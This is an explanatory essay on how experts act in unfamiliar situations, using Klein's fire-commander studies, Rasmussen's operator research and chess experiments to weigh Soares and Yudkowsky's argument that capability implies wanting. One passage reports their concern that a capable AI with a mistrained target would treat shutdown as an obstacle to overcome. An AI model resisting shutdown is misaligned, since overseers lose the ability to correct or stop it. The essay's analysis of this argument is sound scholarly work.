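# How experts act in unfamiliar situations without explicit planning

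## The claim about ends and the human evidence against it

People with long experience of a job often act well without any planning that they notice or can report afterwards. A fire commander orders a crew out of a building, a pilot reaches for the right lever, or a chess master sees a move, and often cannot recall comparing that action with an alternative. Naturalistic decision making is the branch of psychology that studies such people at work, under time pressure and with incomplete information. It developed in the 1980s alongside an older account of deciding, in which a person sets a goal, thinks of several options, works out where each would lead and chooses the best.

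The older account is most convincing when the situation is unfamiliar. Someone who has never met a problem before has no habit to rely on, so it seems they must think about what they want and how to get it. Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence make a similar argument about machines, and conclude more broadly that a system that can cope with new domains will pursue objectives, whether or not its makers intended it to. Experts are a counterexample if they routinely cope with unfamiliar situations without holding an objective in mind. Whether they do depends on what counts as unfamiliar and what counts as holding an objective.

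### The argument from obstacles

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave a short version of the argument in a blog post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He was answering people who had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and who asked when the forecasters of goal-driven AI would change their minds. He replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as a new kind of large engineering project or a long series of novels with careful foreshadowing, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact. His reasoning goes roughly as follows.

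1. A stored response (a habit, a rule, a memorised sequence of moves) works in situations like the ones in which the agent acquired it. A large and only partly observed world keeps producing obstacles of other kinds.
2. When no stored response fits, the agent has to choose among actions that it has never tried there.
3. To choose better than at random, it has to judge what each action would lead to, and it can only judge results against some target.
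4. Obstacles come one after another. An agent that took up a different target at each of them would not arrive anywhere in particular, so the target has to stay put while the actions change.
5. Whatever is competent in new domains therefore carries its objective with it from one obstacle to the next.

Soares's own argument is looser than this. He marks the post as vague, calls its point almost tautological, and relies mostly on step 4, the ability to keep turning back towards the same target after each surprise. He also treats goal-orientation as a matter of degree. Still, he thinks that anyone who imagines an AI succeeding at long tasks without more wanting is imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

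His view matters for AI risk because he also claims that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, though he says he gives even less argument for this. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. A machine that is good at getting past obstacles in general and has picked up the wrong target would be liable to treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

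Soares says an AI wants an outcome, in the behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He does not claim that its internal states resemble human desire. He borrows an example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals without knowing anything about how it worked.

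This definition makes the argument hard to refute, but only by making it nearly a tautology. If competence in new domains means reaching an outcome despite unforeseen obstacles, and wanting means nearly the same thing, then the conclusion follows from the definitions and no study of experts could refute it. A commander who puts out fires in all sorts of buildings "wants" them out in this sense, whatever goes on in her head. But the post also makes claims about what happens inside an agent. Soares says it is hard to imagine a persistent and successful long-term planner that does not contain some fairly strong optimization. Step 3 also concerns an internal process, the judging of results against a target, which an agent may or may not carry out. Human evidence can bear on these claims.

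Yudkowsky and Soares's restatement in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same mixture and still defines wanting by behaviour. *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page on the book's website, says that an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a computer science blog, likewise treats the chapter as an argument that AI has no desires of its own but that one can reason about it as though it did.

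When Yudkowsky and Soares explain why wanting is useful, though, they describe a mechanism. *The Road to Wanting*, another of the book's online supplements, compares a driver who has memorised a list of turns ("sharp left at the gas station") with one who has learned the street map and can work out routes between points she has never travelled between. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, memorised policies generalise much more slowly than a combination of a world model that the agent can keep updating, a search for plans, and something that evaluates outcomes, which is where the end is represented. If the destination changes, the driver with the map takes a different route at once, while the other driver has to learn a new list. In this reference, an agent has a *represented end* when it holds a goal at the moment of acting, so that changing the goal changes the action without relearning.

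The supplement describes steps between a simple device and a planner. A thermostat that turns on the heater below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F keeps a house comfortable in all kinds of weather, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider this already a little like wanting. But nothing in the device predicts consequences, searches through actions or learns. If its sensor sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running. The next example is the digger wasp, which the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described in 1915. A wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes back out for the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, and he got her to do this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp learned after two or three rounds to take the cricket straight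 in.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the wasp from the other colony behaves more purposefully than the stubborn one. They also concede that she may merely have followed a higher-level rule, something like "skip a step if the script keeps failing". An observer who sees only a flexible response to an obstacle cannot tell whether the animal represents an end or has somewhat better reflexes, and the same doubt applies to a fire commander.

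The claim that new problems need a driven, planning solver applies only to problems that are hard enough. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* asks whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persistence and planning, and answers "Possibly", because some simple drug discoveries might be enough and future systems might have better intuitions about drugs than people have. In its view, cancer is less likely to be cured this way, and ageing would surely require a persistent, strategic system. The exception it allows, a very good intuition that happens to work on a new case, is close to what psychologists report of experts.

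### The same argument in psychology

Psychologists disputed the first three steps long before anyone applied them to AI, as Ohlsson (2012) recounts in *The Problems with Problem Solving*. Behaviourists held that the mind consists of associations taken from the environment, so one expects B after A because B has followed A before. Such a mind can only act at random in a situation without precedent, like Edward Thorndike's cats clawing their way out of his puzzle boxes. The Gestalt psychologists objected that people and animals sometimes fail at a problem for a while and then solve it with no prior trial and error, but they could not explain how.

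In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that people can solve unfamiliar problems because they can tentatively choose an action, anticipate its outcome, evaluate that outcome, and back up to try something else if it looks bad. They called this heuristic search. *Search* here means generating possible actions or sequences of actions and testing their results before acting, and *look-ahead* means working out what would follow from an action before taking it. The search takes place in what they called a problem space, which consists of the person's mental picture of the problem, the goal, and the actions the person will consider. Newell and Simon also set a strict standard of proof. An explanation of how people solve a problem had to be a computer program that solved it, and the program's steps had to match what people said while thinking aloud.

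*Means-ends analysis* is one way of steering such a search. The solver compares the present state with the goal and looks for a step that reduces the difference. In Newell and Simon's example, a parent wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can reduce, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so the parent now thinks about how to reach a mechanic. Every step depends on the goal, since he would not have considered the car or its battery if he had wanted his son in the next room.

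Some psychologists thought means-ends analysis described far more than puzzles. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, wrote that the analysis of means-ends problem solving could serve as "a general characterization of the structure of human cognition", although he thought it needed an added notion of strength to explain improvement with practice. Ohlsson is more reserved. He concludes that heuristic search remains the centrepiece of what psychology offers on unfamiliar problems, but that the theory is "seriously incomplete" because it doesn't explain where people get their problem spaces and strategies.

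That gap weakens step 3. Ohlsson separates two kinds of heuristic in Newell and Simon's theory. The solver uses evaluations to judge an outcome, real or imagined, and decide whether to go on or turn back. Preferences are for choosing between actions before their outcomes are known, and researchers often write them as rules of the form "in this kind of situation, do that." A person with very good preferences would hardly need evaluations, because the right action would come up first, and the rule that brought it up would not have to mention the goal. Step 3 assumes that preferences fail in new situations. Perhaps they do, but that is an empirical question about how far preferences learned in one set of situations carry over to others.

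### Rasmussen's three levels

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Danish research establishment at Risø, came to the question from studying industrial accidents. *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) draws on think-aloud records from operators starting up thermal power stations. The records contained very little planning. The operators mostly announced what state the plant was in and what they were doing, and they seemed to know where to look next. Rasmussen concluded that a "process feel", a largely subconscious model of how the plant behaves, controlled their work, rather than decisions among alternatives. The records showed more detailed reasoning only when a subtask was unfamiliar.

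He arranged the operators' mental steps as a ladder. A beginner would climb one side (notice that something needs doing, observe, identify the state of the plant, work out what it means for safety and efficiency, choose a goal) and come down the other (define the task, plan the procedure, carry it out). Skilled operators seldom took every step. They went straight from an observation to a task, or from a cue to an action, and skipped the upper rungs, where a person considers goals.

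Evidence of this kind may be incomplete because people don't always mention their plans. Such plans may be hard to put into words, or it may be difficult to keep talking for hours. Rasmussen recognised this problem, and thought it more reasonable to assume that the operators were using processes nobody can verbalise. If he was right, the records cannot show whether any of those processes involved a goal. Unfamiliar episodes were also too rare in the power stations to study there, so he turned to electronics technicians looking for faults and analysed 40 of their records in detail. The technicians did reason aloud, but they also kept to routine search procedures in cases where some thought about the evidence they already had would have saved them work.

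By 1983 Rasmussen had developed these observations into a scheme of three levels. Skill-based performance is smooth, automated movement, such as riding a bicycle, that runs without conscious control once the person has formed an intention. In rule-based performance, the person responds to a familiar situation with a stored rule or procedure, which may come from experience, instructions, or earlier problem solving. In knowledge-based performance, no rule is available, so the person formulates the goal explicitly, considers different plans, and tests their effects against the goal, either by trying them out or by running them through a mental model of the system.

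Rasmussen held that people acting at the rule-based level very often don't formulate a goal. The goal is implicit in the situation that triggers the rule. The behaviour is still purposive because only rules that worked in the past have survived, a process he likened to the survival of the fittest. He therefore distinguished action oriented towards a goal from action controlled by it, and put most activity in familiar surroundings in the goal-oriented class. He thought it would be hopelessly inefficient to correct a task of many steps by comparing the final outcome with the goal, since this would often amount to blind search.

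Moving from rules to reasoning is difficult, partly, Rasmussen argued, because of how people read their instruments. Someone following a rule treats a reading as a sign that calls for a known action, while someone reasoning about the plant treats it as a symbol that stands for a property of the plant and can be used in a prediction. Rasmussen's example was the testimony operators gave to Congress after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator had taken a high level in the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit, to mean that there was too much water, because he was interpreting the gauge by the emergency procedure. No procedure had been written for what was happening, and another operator said that the crew was still trying to determine which one to use.

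Rasmussen said of people, as Soares and Yudkowsky say of machines, that when stored responses run out in an unfamiliar situation, control has to pass to a process that holds the goal explicitly and tests plans against it. This is doubtful as a description of what people will do, since the crew at Three Mile Island kept looking for a rule. It is more plausible as a claim about what good performance requires, but one accident is weak evidence for that, because nobody knows whether reasoning from the goal would have saved the reactor.

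Reports from experts seem to contradict both versions. A commander arriving at a fire has never faced that combination of building, wind and crew before. Under Rasmussen's scheme, the commander should therefore need explicit goals and rival plans, and under step 3, a good choice should involve judging results against a target. Yet the fire commanders whom the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed mostly said that they had not compared options, and pilots and strong chess players give similar accounts. If the situations were new and the actions were good, people can apparently be competent in new situations without doing what the argument requires.

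### What counts as new, and three questions to keep apart

There are at least three degrees of novelty. A situation can be a new instance of a known type, like a kitchen fire in a house the commander has never entered. It can be a new combination of known parts, like a trip along streets that the driver knows but has never joined up in that order. Or it can fit no known type, as at Three Mile Island. The argument from obstacles is weak for new instances, where the stored response works, and strongest where no known type fits. New combinations are disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares use them to show the advantage of a map and a search, while Rasmussen thought that skilled people are efficient because they compose familiar subroutines into whatever sequence the task needs, with much of the composing done below awareness.

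Novelty also depends on the person. An alarm that a veteran sees as a new instance of a familiar type may fit no type a trainee knows. It is therefore easy to argue in a circle by calling a situation familiar whenever an expert handled it without planning and unfamiliar whenever the expert planned. To test a claim about how experts handle unfamiliar situations, a researcher has to rate the novelty of each case independently of how the expert handled it.

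The argument itself runs together three questions that can have different answers. Is there search at the moment of acting? Is the end represented at that moment? Did search or selection take place earlier? Yudkowsky and Soares insist on something close to the last distinction when they separate a device from whoever designed it. The engineer who built the thermostat had a prediction about what it would do, and the thermostat has none. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, wanted fame and promotion, while the machine searched through chess moves. The cases so far come out like this:

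| Case | Search while acting | End represented while acting | Earlier search or selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver with a memorised list of turns | No | No | Yes, someone found the route |
| Driver with a street map | Yes | Yes | Only in learning the map |
| Thermostat with fixed switching points | No | No | Yes, by the engineer |
| Thermostat with a dial | No | Yes, in a minimal way | Yes, by the engineer |
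| Deep Blue | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its engineers |
| Wasp that repeats the inspection | No | Apparently not | Yes, by natural selection |
| Operator following a stored rule | No | Often not, according to Rasmussen | Yes, the rule survived earlier trials |

The thermostat with a dial is a trivial case, but it shows that a system can represent an end without searching among options. Turning the dial changes the device's behavior at once. A commander's report that she compared no options is therefore evidence about search, but hardly any evidence about ends. If her aim had been to save the building next door, she might have acted just as quickly but quite differently. Testing this would require changing her aim and observing what she did.

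The argument faces a different difficulty if an expert's first idea is good because years of trial, error and deliberate thought have gone into it. In that case results were judged, as step 3 requires, but before the fire. A defender of the argument can count that in its favour. But a stored result suited the goals and surroundings in which the expert acquired it, and unlike a live search, it does not reflect any later change in them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the feedback loops that natural selection built into the body, which kept organisms alive in past environments but can kill them in a new one.

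## How recognition supplies a course of action

Klein and his colleagues guessed that experienced fire commanders would compare only two options, since nobody at a spreading fire has time to weigh ten. They thought this was a radical guess. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by ShadowBox Training, a company that trains people for high-stakes work, describes the start of the first interview. "This is going to be a short interview," the fire chief said. "I don't make decisions." He said he just followed protocol, but when Klein asked to see it, he admitted that it wasn't written down.

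In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a report for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) concluded that fire commanders usually considered only one option. They proposed the *recognition-primed decision* (RPD) model, in which recognising a type of situation brings a workable action to mind first.

### From cues to action

One of their incidents, a fire at a plastics factory, shows the steps. The commander saw smoke coming from the front of the building when he arrived, took it for a simple fire, and had his crew aim their hoses at its source. When water hits the seat of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. This smoke didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside, and he sent firefighters to the roof to open a vent. They reported that the roof felt spongy towards the back. All roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced people,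 so he went up to check. He then ordered everyone off because the fire was probably right below them.

In the model, the commander picks up cues, such as the place and colour of the smoke, and matches them to a *prototype*, a remembered type of situation that combines many experiences. Officers rarely reasoned from particular fires they remembered, though Klein and colleagues had expected them to. An officer who has been to hundreds of house fires usually has no single one in mind, but he knows how they tend to go, the standard layouts, and how to approach them. One commander did draw on a specific memory. He saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and moved the crowd back.

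Other things come to mind with the match. Tissington (2004), in *Command decisions*, lists four by-products of recognition:

- expectancies, such as white smoke within a minute;
- relevant cues, so that the commander knows where to look next;
- plausible goals, meaning what he can reasonably try to achieve here;
- typical actions, with the most typical one first.

The match comes with an action, so the commander always has something ready to do. It also comes with expectations, which he can check against events to find out if the match was wrong.

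Most of the skill is in recognising the kind of situation. A novice can memorise the rule that crews should leave when a roof is about to collapse, but can't tell when a roof is about to collapse. Klein and colleagues looked for rules behind the officers' decisions that a complete beginner could apply safely, and found none.

*Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes a later version of the model, with three variants. In the simplest, which Klein thinks is probably also the most common, the decision maker recognises the situation and carries out the typical action. In the second, the situation is unclear or something has violated an expectation, so the decision maker has to diagnose it. One way is to build a story that explains the scattered information and, if several stories are possible, judge which is most plausible. In the third, the decision maker understands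 the situation but checks the action by imagining how it would unfold, which Klein calls *mental simulation*, and changes or rejects it if a problem appears. One officer in the fire study did this when he had to secure a woman hanging from a highway sign, and another when he had to get an injured driver out of a crashed car. Klein's claim that experts seldom compare options is about actions, since they may well compare explanations when diagnosing a situation.

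In the model's 1988 diagram, goals are an input to the match, together with the cues and the causes at work. In the 1997 version they are an output, because the decision maker recognises reasonable goals as part of recognising the situation. This difference bears on whether an expert has a represented end. If the goal is an input, a commander with a different goal may see the same scene as a different type of situation and immediately act differently. If it is only an output, it comes as a package with the action, much as Rasmussen thought it did for operators following rules, and a commander with an unusual aim would need something besides recognition.

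### What the fire commanders reported

The 26 officers came from fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis. They had between 12 and 37 years of experience, with a mean of 23, and sixteen of them were chiefs. Each described an incident that had been hard to command or unusual. The officer first told the story from beginning to end. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back over it, asking at each decision what the objective was, what information the officer had, and what else he had considered. An interview took about two hours. Klein and colleagues collected 32 incidents (29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak) with 156 decision points.

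A decision point was a moment when someone could have acted differently, whether or not the officer had noticed. Klein and colleagues needed this definition because the officers rarely thought they were choosing. If an officer couldn't think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might have mistakenly tried, and sometimes suggested an alternative themselves.

They sorted the decision points by how the officer had arrived at the action, and counted one long fire at an oil pumping station separately because the local firefighters had no experience of anything like it:

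| How the officer arrived at the action | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched the situation to a prototype | 10 | 114 | 124 |
| Recalled a particular earlier incident | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Constructed an option for an unfamiliar situation | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Deliberated between options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Picked from options that someone else offered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
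| Applied a rule without regard to context | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Matching of one kind or the other accounts for 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81%. The officers compared options in 18 cases, or just under 12%. (Elsewhere in the report the number of comparisons is 16, which makes little difference.)

The officers based these comparisons on one or a few considerations, such as safety or time, and none went through all the advantages and disadvantages. One had to choose which of the neighbouring buildings to try to save. Another, at a gas leak, considered breaking into an empty house but decided against it because he didn't want the public to think of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". A third had to choose between a hand ladder and the remains of a burned staircase to get a firefighter into an attic.

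By their own estimates, the officers made 122 of the 156 decisions in less than a minute. Outside the pumping station fire, they made 108 of the 117 decisions based on a match that quickly, but only five of the ten in which they deliberated. The estimates are rough, since the coders recorded answers like "immediately" as less than a minute. They also leave out the time officers spent sizing up the scene, which Klein and colleagues admit was often the most important part of the decision.

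The result looks a little cleaner in later accounts than in the tables. ShadowBox Training cites 117 recognition-primed decisions out of 134, leaving out the pumping station fire, and says that most of the decisions made in other ways came from that fire. In the tables, the fire accounts for 12 of those 29 decisions. At the other incidents, the officers still deliberated or had to construct an option about one time in eight. Leaving out the fire may make sense for a company that trains people for typical emergencies, but it is one of the study's most useful incidents for understanding how experts handle unfamiliar situations.

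### Goals in the apartment fire

Klein and colleagues also tracked goals. Their checklist for coding an officer's awareness of the situation included search and rescue, fire control and saving property. They recorded a change in awareness only when new information shifted a goal or subgoal, and most incidents had three to five such changes.

The most abrupt shift came on a December evening in 1981, at a four-storey apartment building where a caller had reported a basement fire. The captain in charge saw no smoke or flames at the front, so he went round to the basement, where he found a clothes chute on fire, with flames running up past the ceiling. He thought the fire could be contained and wanted to put it out. His rule for a fire climbing a vertical shaft was to attack it from above, so he sent in a crew with a hose, intending them to start on the second floor. He didn't tell them which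 floor, and they went to the first, which the fire had already spread past. The crews he sent to the second and third floors were also too late.

Then the captain came round to the front and saw flames rolling along the ceiling at the top of the glass-walled front stairwell. His main goal became getting the residents out. He sent a crew to search the fourth floor, radioed for reinforcements, and had them protect the front staircase and push the fire back down the hall. About twenty people got out. The staircase had meant little to him while he was trying to put out the fire, but it became one of the first things to protect once residents needed it to escape.

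The scene changed along with the captain's goal, so his new action doesn't show that he held a goal in mind and chose his actions by it. Flames at the top of a stairwell in an occupied building may have matched another prototype, one whose typical action is search and rescue. In that case the new goal and the new action both came from the new cues, and he didn't need the goal to choose the action. The report leaves unclear which cues these were. Its main text mentions smoke coming from the eaves, while the longer account in the appendix describes flames on the landing.

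An ordinary house fire in the same study provides better evidence. The officer had sent a crew inside with a hose to hit the seat of the fire. The interviewers asked about going round the house, breaking some windows and attacking from the back, which might have been faster. He had never considered it, because it would have driven the fire further into the house. But he said it might be appropriate if nobody was inside, if the house wasn't worth saving, or if an attack from inside would endanger the buildings next door. These conditions mostly concern what there is to save rather than what the fire looks like, so the officer evidently knew how the right action depended on the aim. At the interview, though, he had time to think and someone to prompt him, so his answer doesn't show whether he was using that knowledge when he gave the order.

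### Weaknesses of the interviews

All this rests on what people remembered about their own thinking. Thirteen of the 32 incidents were more than a year old, and four were more than five years old. An officer might forget a comparison that had taken two seconds, and could never report one that he hadn't been conscious of. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had criticized this kind of evidence in 1977, citing experiments in which people seemed hardly aware of what had influenced their responses. Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked officers to recreate what they were seeing, hearing and thinking at a given moment, and had never simply asked why they did something. They also pointed out that officers firmly rejected options the interviewers suggested, so they probably weren't just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the officers'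 reports could still be wrong.

The coding is a bigger problem. Members of the team read and criticised each other's work, but nobody tested whether two coders working separately would put the same decision in the same category. The interviewers probed first for rules, calculation and deliberation, and looked for other descriptions only when they found none of these. This made them less likely to overlook a comparison, but it also means that "matched to a prototype" was partly a label for decisions the officer couldn't describe in any other way. The 81% is good evidence that officers seldom noticed themselves comparing options, but weaker evidence that they were matching prototypes.

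The percentage also depends on how a decision point is defined. If the interviewers had divided the routine parts of each incident more finely, the share attributed to recognition would have gone up. The 156 points are also far from independent, since they come from 26 people, some of whom described the same fire.

Klein and colleagues studied how decisions were made and didn't score whether they were right, so the study can't show that recognition produces good actions. They mention errors of judgement in some of the incidents. For example, the captain at the apartment fire spent his first minutes chasing the flames upstairs because he had started before he had seen the whole building. Klein and colleagues said they presented their data only as a source of hypotheses, not as "firm evidence supporting our model", although the Army's foreword to the same report states that the study had validated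 the approach.

### Tests in other occupations

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) studied the officers who direct air defence on US Navy AEGIS cruisers in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*. When the commanding officer and the tactical action officer assessed a situation, 87% of their exchanges of information involved matching events to ones they had met before, and 12% involved making up a story to explain them. When they chose an action, they recognised an applicable tactic from the rules of engagement 94% of the time. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) studied actual air-defence incidents in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, and according to Klein, the officers compared options less than 5% of the time.

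These figures resemble those from the fires, but "recognition" means something different here. The fire commanders drew on their own experience, while the naval officers mostly recognised which tactic was called for by rules of engagement that other people had worked out in advance. The figures also don't measure how accurate the recognition was. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, which prompted the Navy to start a research programme on decisions under stress.

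Klein estimates that between 50% and 95% of decisions fit the model in studies of tank platoon leaders, design engineers, firefighters and military planners. The engineers rarely compared options even though they worked under little time pressure, so haste can't be the whole explanation. Klein does expect people to compare options when they are novices, have plenty of time, must justify their choice to others, or need the best option rather than just a workable one. He wasn't a neutral judge, since he was writing to persuade the Army of the value of this research, but he doesn't seem to have exaggerated, because his estimate goes as low as 50%.

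Klein and three colleagues used chess to test whether the first idea is any good, because chess moves can be rated independently. They gave 16 skilled players four difficult positions each, asked them to think aloud, and noted the first move each player mentioned in each position. The positions came from games that panels of grandmasters had analysed, awarding points to the moves they considered playable. Of the 64 first moves, 41 (about two thirds) had earned points, compared with only 20 of the 124 legal moves (about one sixth).

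The players' first ideas were much better than chance. Chance is a weak comparison, because anyone who knows a little chess can avoid many of the worst legal moves. A comparison with weaker players would have shown more about the effect of experience. The other 23 first moves scored zero, so a player who always played the first idea would have made an unplayable move about a third of the time, at least in positions as hard as these.

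### When a first idea deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, unlike Klein, came to the study of intuition through a case where it failed. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were practically worthless, but the feeling didn't go away. He and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed.

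Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agree with Herbert Simon that intuition is nothing more than recognition, and they name two conditions under which it becomes a skill. First, the environment must be regular, which means that cues people can pick up have a stable relationship to what happens next or to the results of possible actions. Second, people must have an adequate chance to learn these relationships through long practice with quick and clear feedback. In their view, firefighting and medicine have fairly regular environments. Because long-term political forecasting and predicting individual stock prices lack this regularity, people who do them for years become more confident but not more skilled.

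Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. When researchers questioned them about specific cases, they found that the nurses were relying on a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. By contrast, a physician in the early 20th century only seemed to have this kind of skill. He often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked it by feeling the patient's tongue. His hunches came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so spread the disease himself.

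The physician would have felt as sure as the nurses did. According to Kahneman and Klein, a skilled intuition feels no different from an unskilled one, and confidence is a poor guide even for professionals. Whether to trust an expert's first idea depends on the environment and on what the expert has had the opportunity to learn. A fire commander may meet both conditions for house fires but fail the second for a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. The laws of physics are the same there, but he has never had a chance to learn how they affect such a building.

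Neither condition involves goals. This doesn't matter for the nurses, because whether an infant has an infection doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Fire commanders, however, recognise what to do as well as what is happening. If a commander's goals change, he should still be able to read the smoke as well as before, but the action that comes to mind may no longer be as good.

### How new the incidents were

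Klein and colleagues chose incidents for their difficulty and classed 12 of the 32 as primarily non-routine, but they say that many of the individual decisions were routine. Most of the 124 prototype matches were probably new instances of a known type. This is uncertain because the coding doesn't separate the novelty of a situation from the way the officer responded. For example, a decision counts as "constructed" only if the officer faced an unfamiliar situation and had to come up with an option. The chess experiment doesn't resolve this, since Kahneman and Klein count chess among the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge.

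For two of the fires, there is evidence of how new the situation was that doesn't depend on how anyone decided what to do. In one, a tanker truck full of jet fuel had overturned and caught fire on a highway ramp during the morning rush hour, with a second tanker about fifty feet behind it. The chief had never dealt with a tanker fire. He was relieved to see that the tank had ruptured lengthwise, because an explosion was less likely than if it had split in half. Soon after arriving, he had asked for a rescue unit, police to stop the traffic, and a crew with foam. He kept his men back until streams of water were protecting them. When burning fuel got into the sewers and a drain behind him exploded, he called for more help and put the next chief to arrive in charge of that problem. He already knew about ruptured tanks, foam, traffic and protective streams, so the fire looks like a new combination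 of familiar parts. He seems to have handled it about as quickly as the others handled house fires.

The pumping station fire fitted no type that the local firefighters knew. They matched the situation to a prototype in 10 of 22 decisions there (45%), compared with 85% at the other incidents. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, because they made many of those decisions in groups and had a week to make them. The argument from obstacles is strongest when experts have no stored response to use, but the founding study of the RPD model includes only 22 decisions that bear on that point, all from one fire.

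## How experts test an action by imagining it

Recognition gives an experienced person an action to start with, but that action may not suit the situation. In Klein's chess experiment, about a third of the players' first ideas were unplayable. Mental simulation, the second part of Klein's account of expert choice, lets experts catch such mistakes before acting. They imagine carrying out the action, and if it goes wrong, they try to repair it. If they can't, they drop it and consider the next one that comes to mind.

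According to Klein and colleagues, the fire officers examined an action only when something about the scene made its match to a prototype doubtful. They say officers commonly did this by imagining the action, but don't report how often. Officers rarely gave up one action for another. Klein and colleagues identified more than one option at only 28 of the 156 decision points, and they counted 16 of those where officers compared options. That leaves about a dozen where officers could have considered options one after another.

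### Two rescues

On a winter evening in 1985, a woman went over the side of a highway overpass and landed on the metal bars that held up a road sign. She lay face down and half conscious above an interstate. Two firefighters climbed out and held her arms and legs while the lieutenant in charge of the rescue squad worked out how to secure her.

He first thought of the Kingsley harness, which is the standard equipment and snaps on quickly, but it straps on from the front. He imagined his crew moving her into position and realised that this would endanger both her and them. He thought that attaching it from behind would strain her back badly, and tests the next day showed that he was right. He next considered a Howd strap, another standard device, but that also goes on from the front, and he couldn't think of a different way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Finally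 he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It has a single buckle, it can go on from behind, and a rope could tie it to the crew above. Nobody had used one in that kind of rescue before. He ordered it brought out less than a minute after reaching the overpass.

The lieutenant never compared these options with one another. The first two seem to have come to him ready-made and in order, and Klein and colleagues suggest that a prototype may include a queue of actions rather than just one. He had to construct the other two.

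The ladder belt didn't work either. It is made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and even at its tightest it was too big for a slender woman in a thin jacket. When she began to slide off the bar, the lieutenant had her guided down towards a ladder that another crew had raised from the road. She slipped through the belt and fell, luckily into the arms of the men on the ladder. The lieutenant had imagined how the belt would go on, but apparently not whether it would hold her. He realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope around her wrists. Rope hadn't occurred to him because firefighters no longer thought of it as a main rescue tool. People can use mental simulation to test only the options that come to mind, and they find only the flaws they think to picture.

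The second rescue went better. A car had apparently rolled over on an interstate, leaving its driver slumped inside with the doors jammed and the roof almost torn off. Other firefighters were shouting for the "jaws of life", a hydraulic tool for prying metal apart, which was the usual way to open such a car. The acting lieutenant realised that he could lift the man out through the top. He had heard of this being done but had never tried it. He spent a few seconds imagining the angle of the lift, where to support the driver's back, and how to turn him. The lift worked in his imagination, so he went through it at least once more and then gave the order. His crew cut the roof away and started to lift. The driver's legs were wedged under the dashboard, which the lieutenant hadn't foreseen, but other firefighters freed them and the rescue succeeded.

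Officers also used their imagination to work out what had already happened. When the captain at the apartment fire saw that the fire had reached the top floor, he pictured it climbing the clothes chute, hitting the ceiling and spreading along the hall towards the front of the building. From this he could tell where the fire had been and where it was going, and so where to send the new crews.

### A narrow search

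The lieutenant at the overpass was searching, because he thought of possible actions and imagined their results before he acted. He could still have truthfully said that he hadn't compared any options, so the low rate of comparisons in the fire study doesn't measure how often officers searched.

His search was tiny compared with a complete one. Someone who must make *N* decisions in a row, with *K* options each time, faces *K*<sup>*N*</sup> possible sequences (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026, in the review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*). A chess player often has about 30 legal moves, so looking four steps ahead along every branch gives 30<sup>4</sup> = 810,000 end points, while following a single line gives one.

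People couldn't search the full tree anyway. Brain recordings that Kuperwajs and colleagues review suggest that people simulate a plan at about 800 milliseconds a step, in a process that probably corresponds to the conscious experience of planning. At that speed, a line of four steps takes about three seconds, and a minute allows perhaps 75 steps. Spending just one step on each of the 810,000 end points would take more than a week.

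The same recordings also show a faster process, in which patterns of activity for successive states follow each other at intervals of 40 to 200 milliseconds. Nobody knows yet whether its role in planning differs from that of the slow one. But if people use it to look ahead, some of their search may be too fast to report. A commander who says he just knew what to do may have looked ahead without deliberating or noticing that he did.

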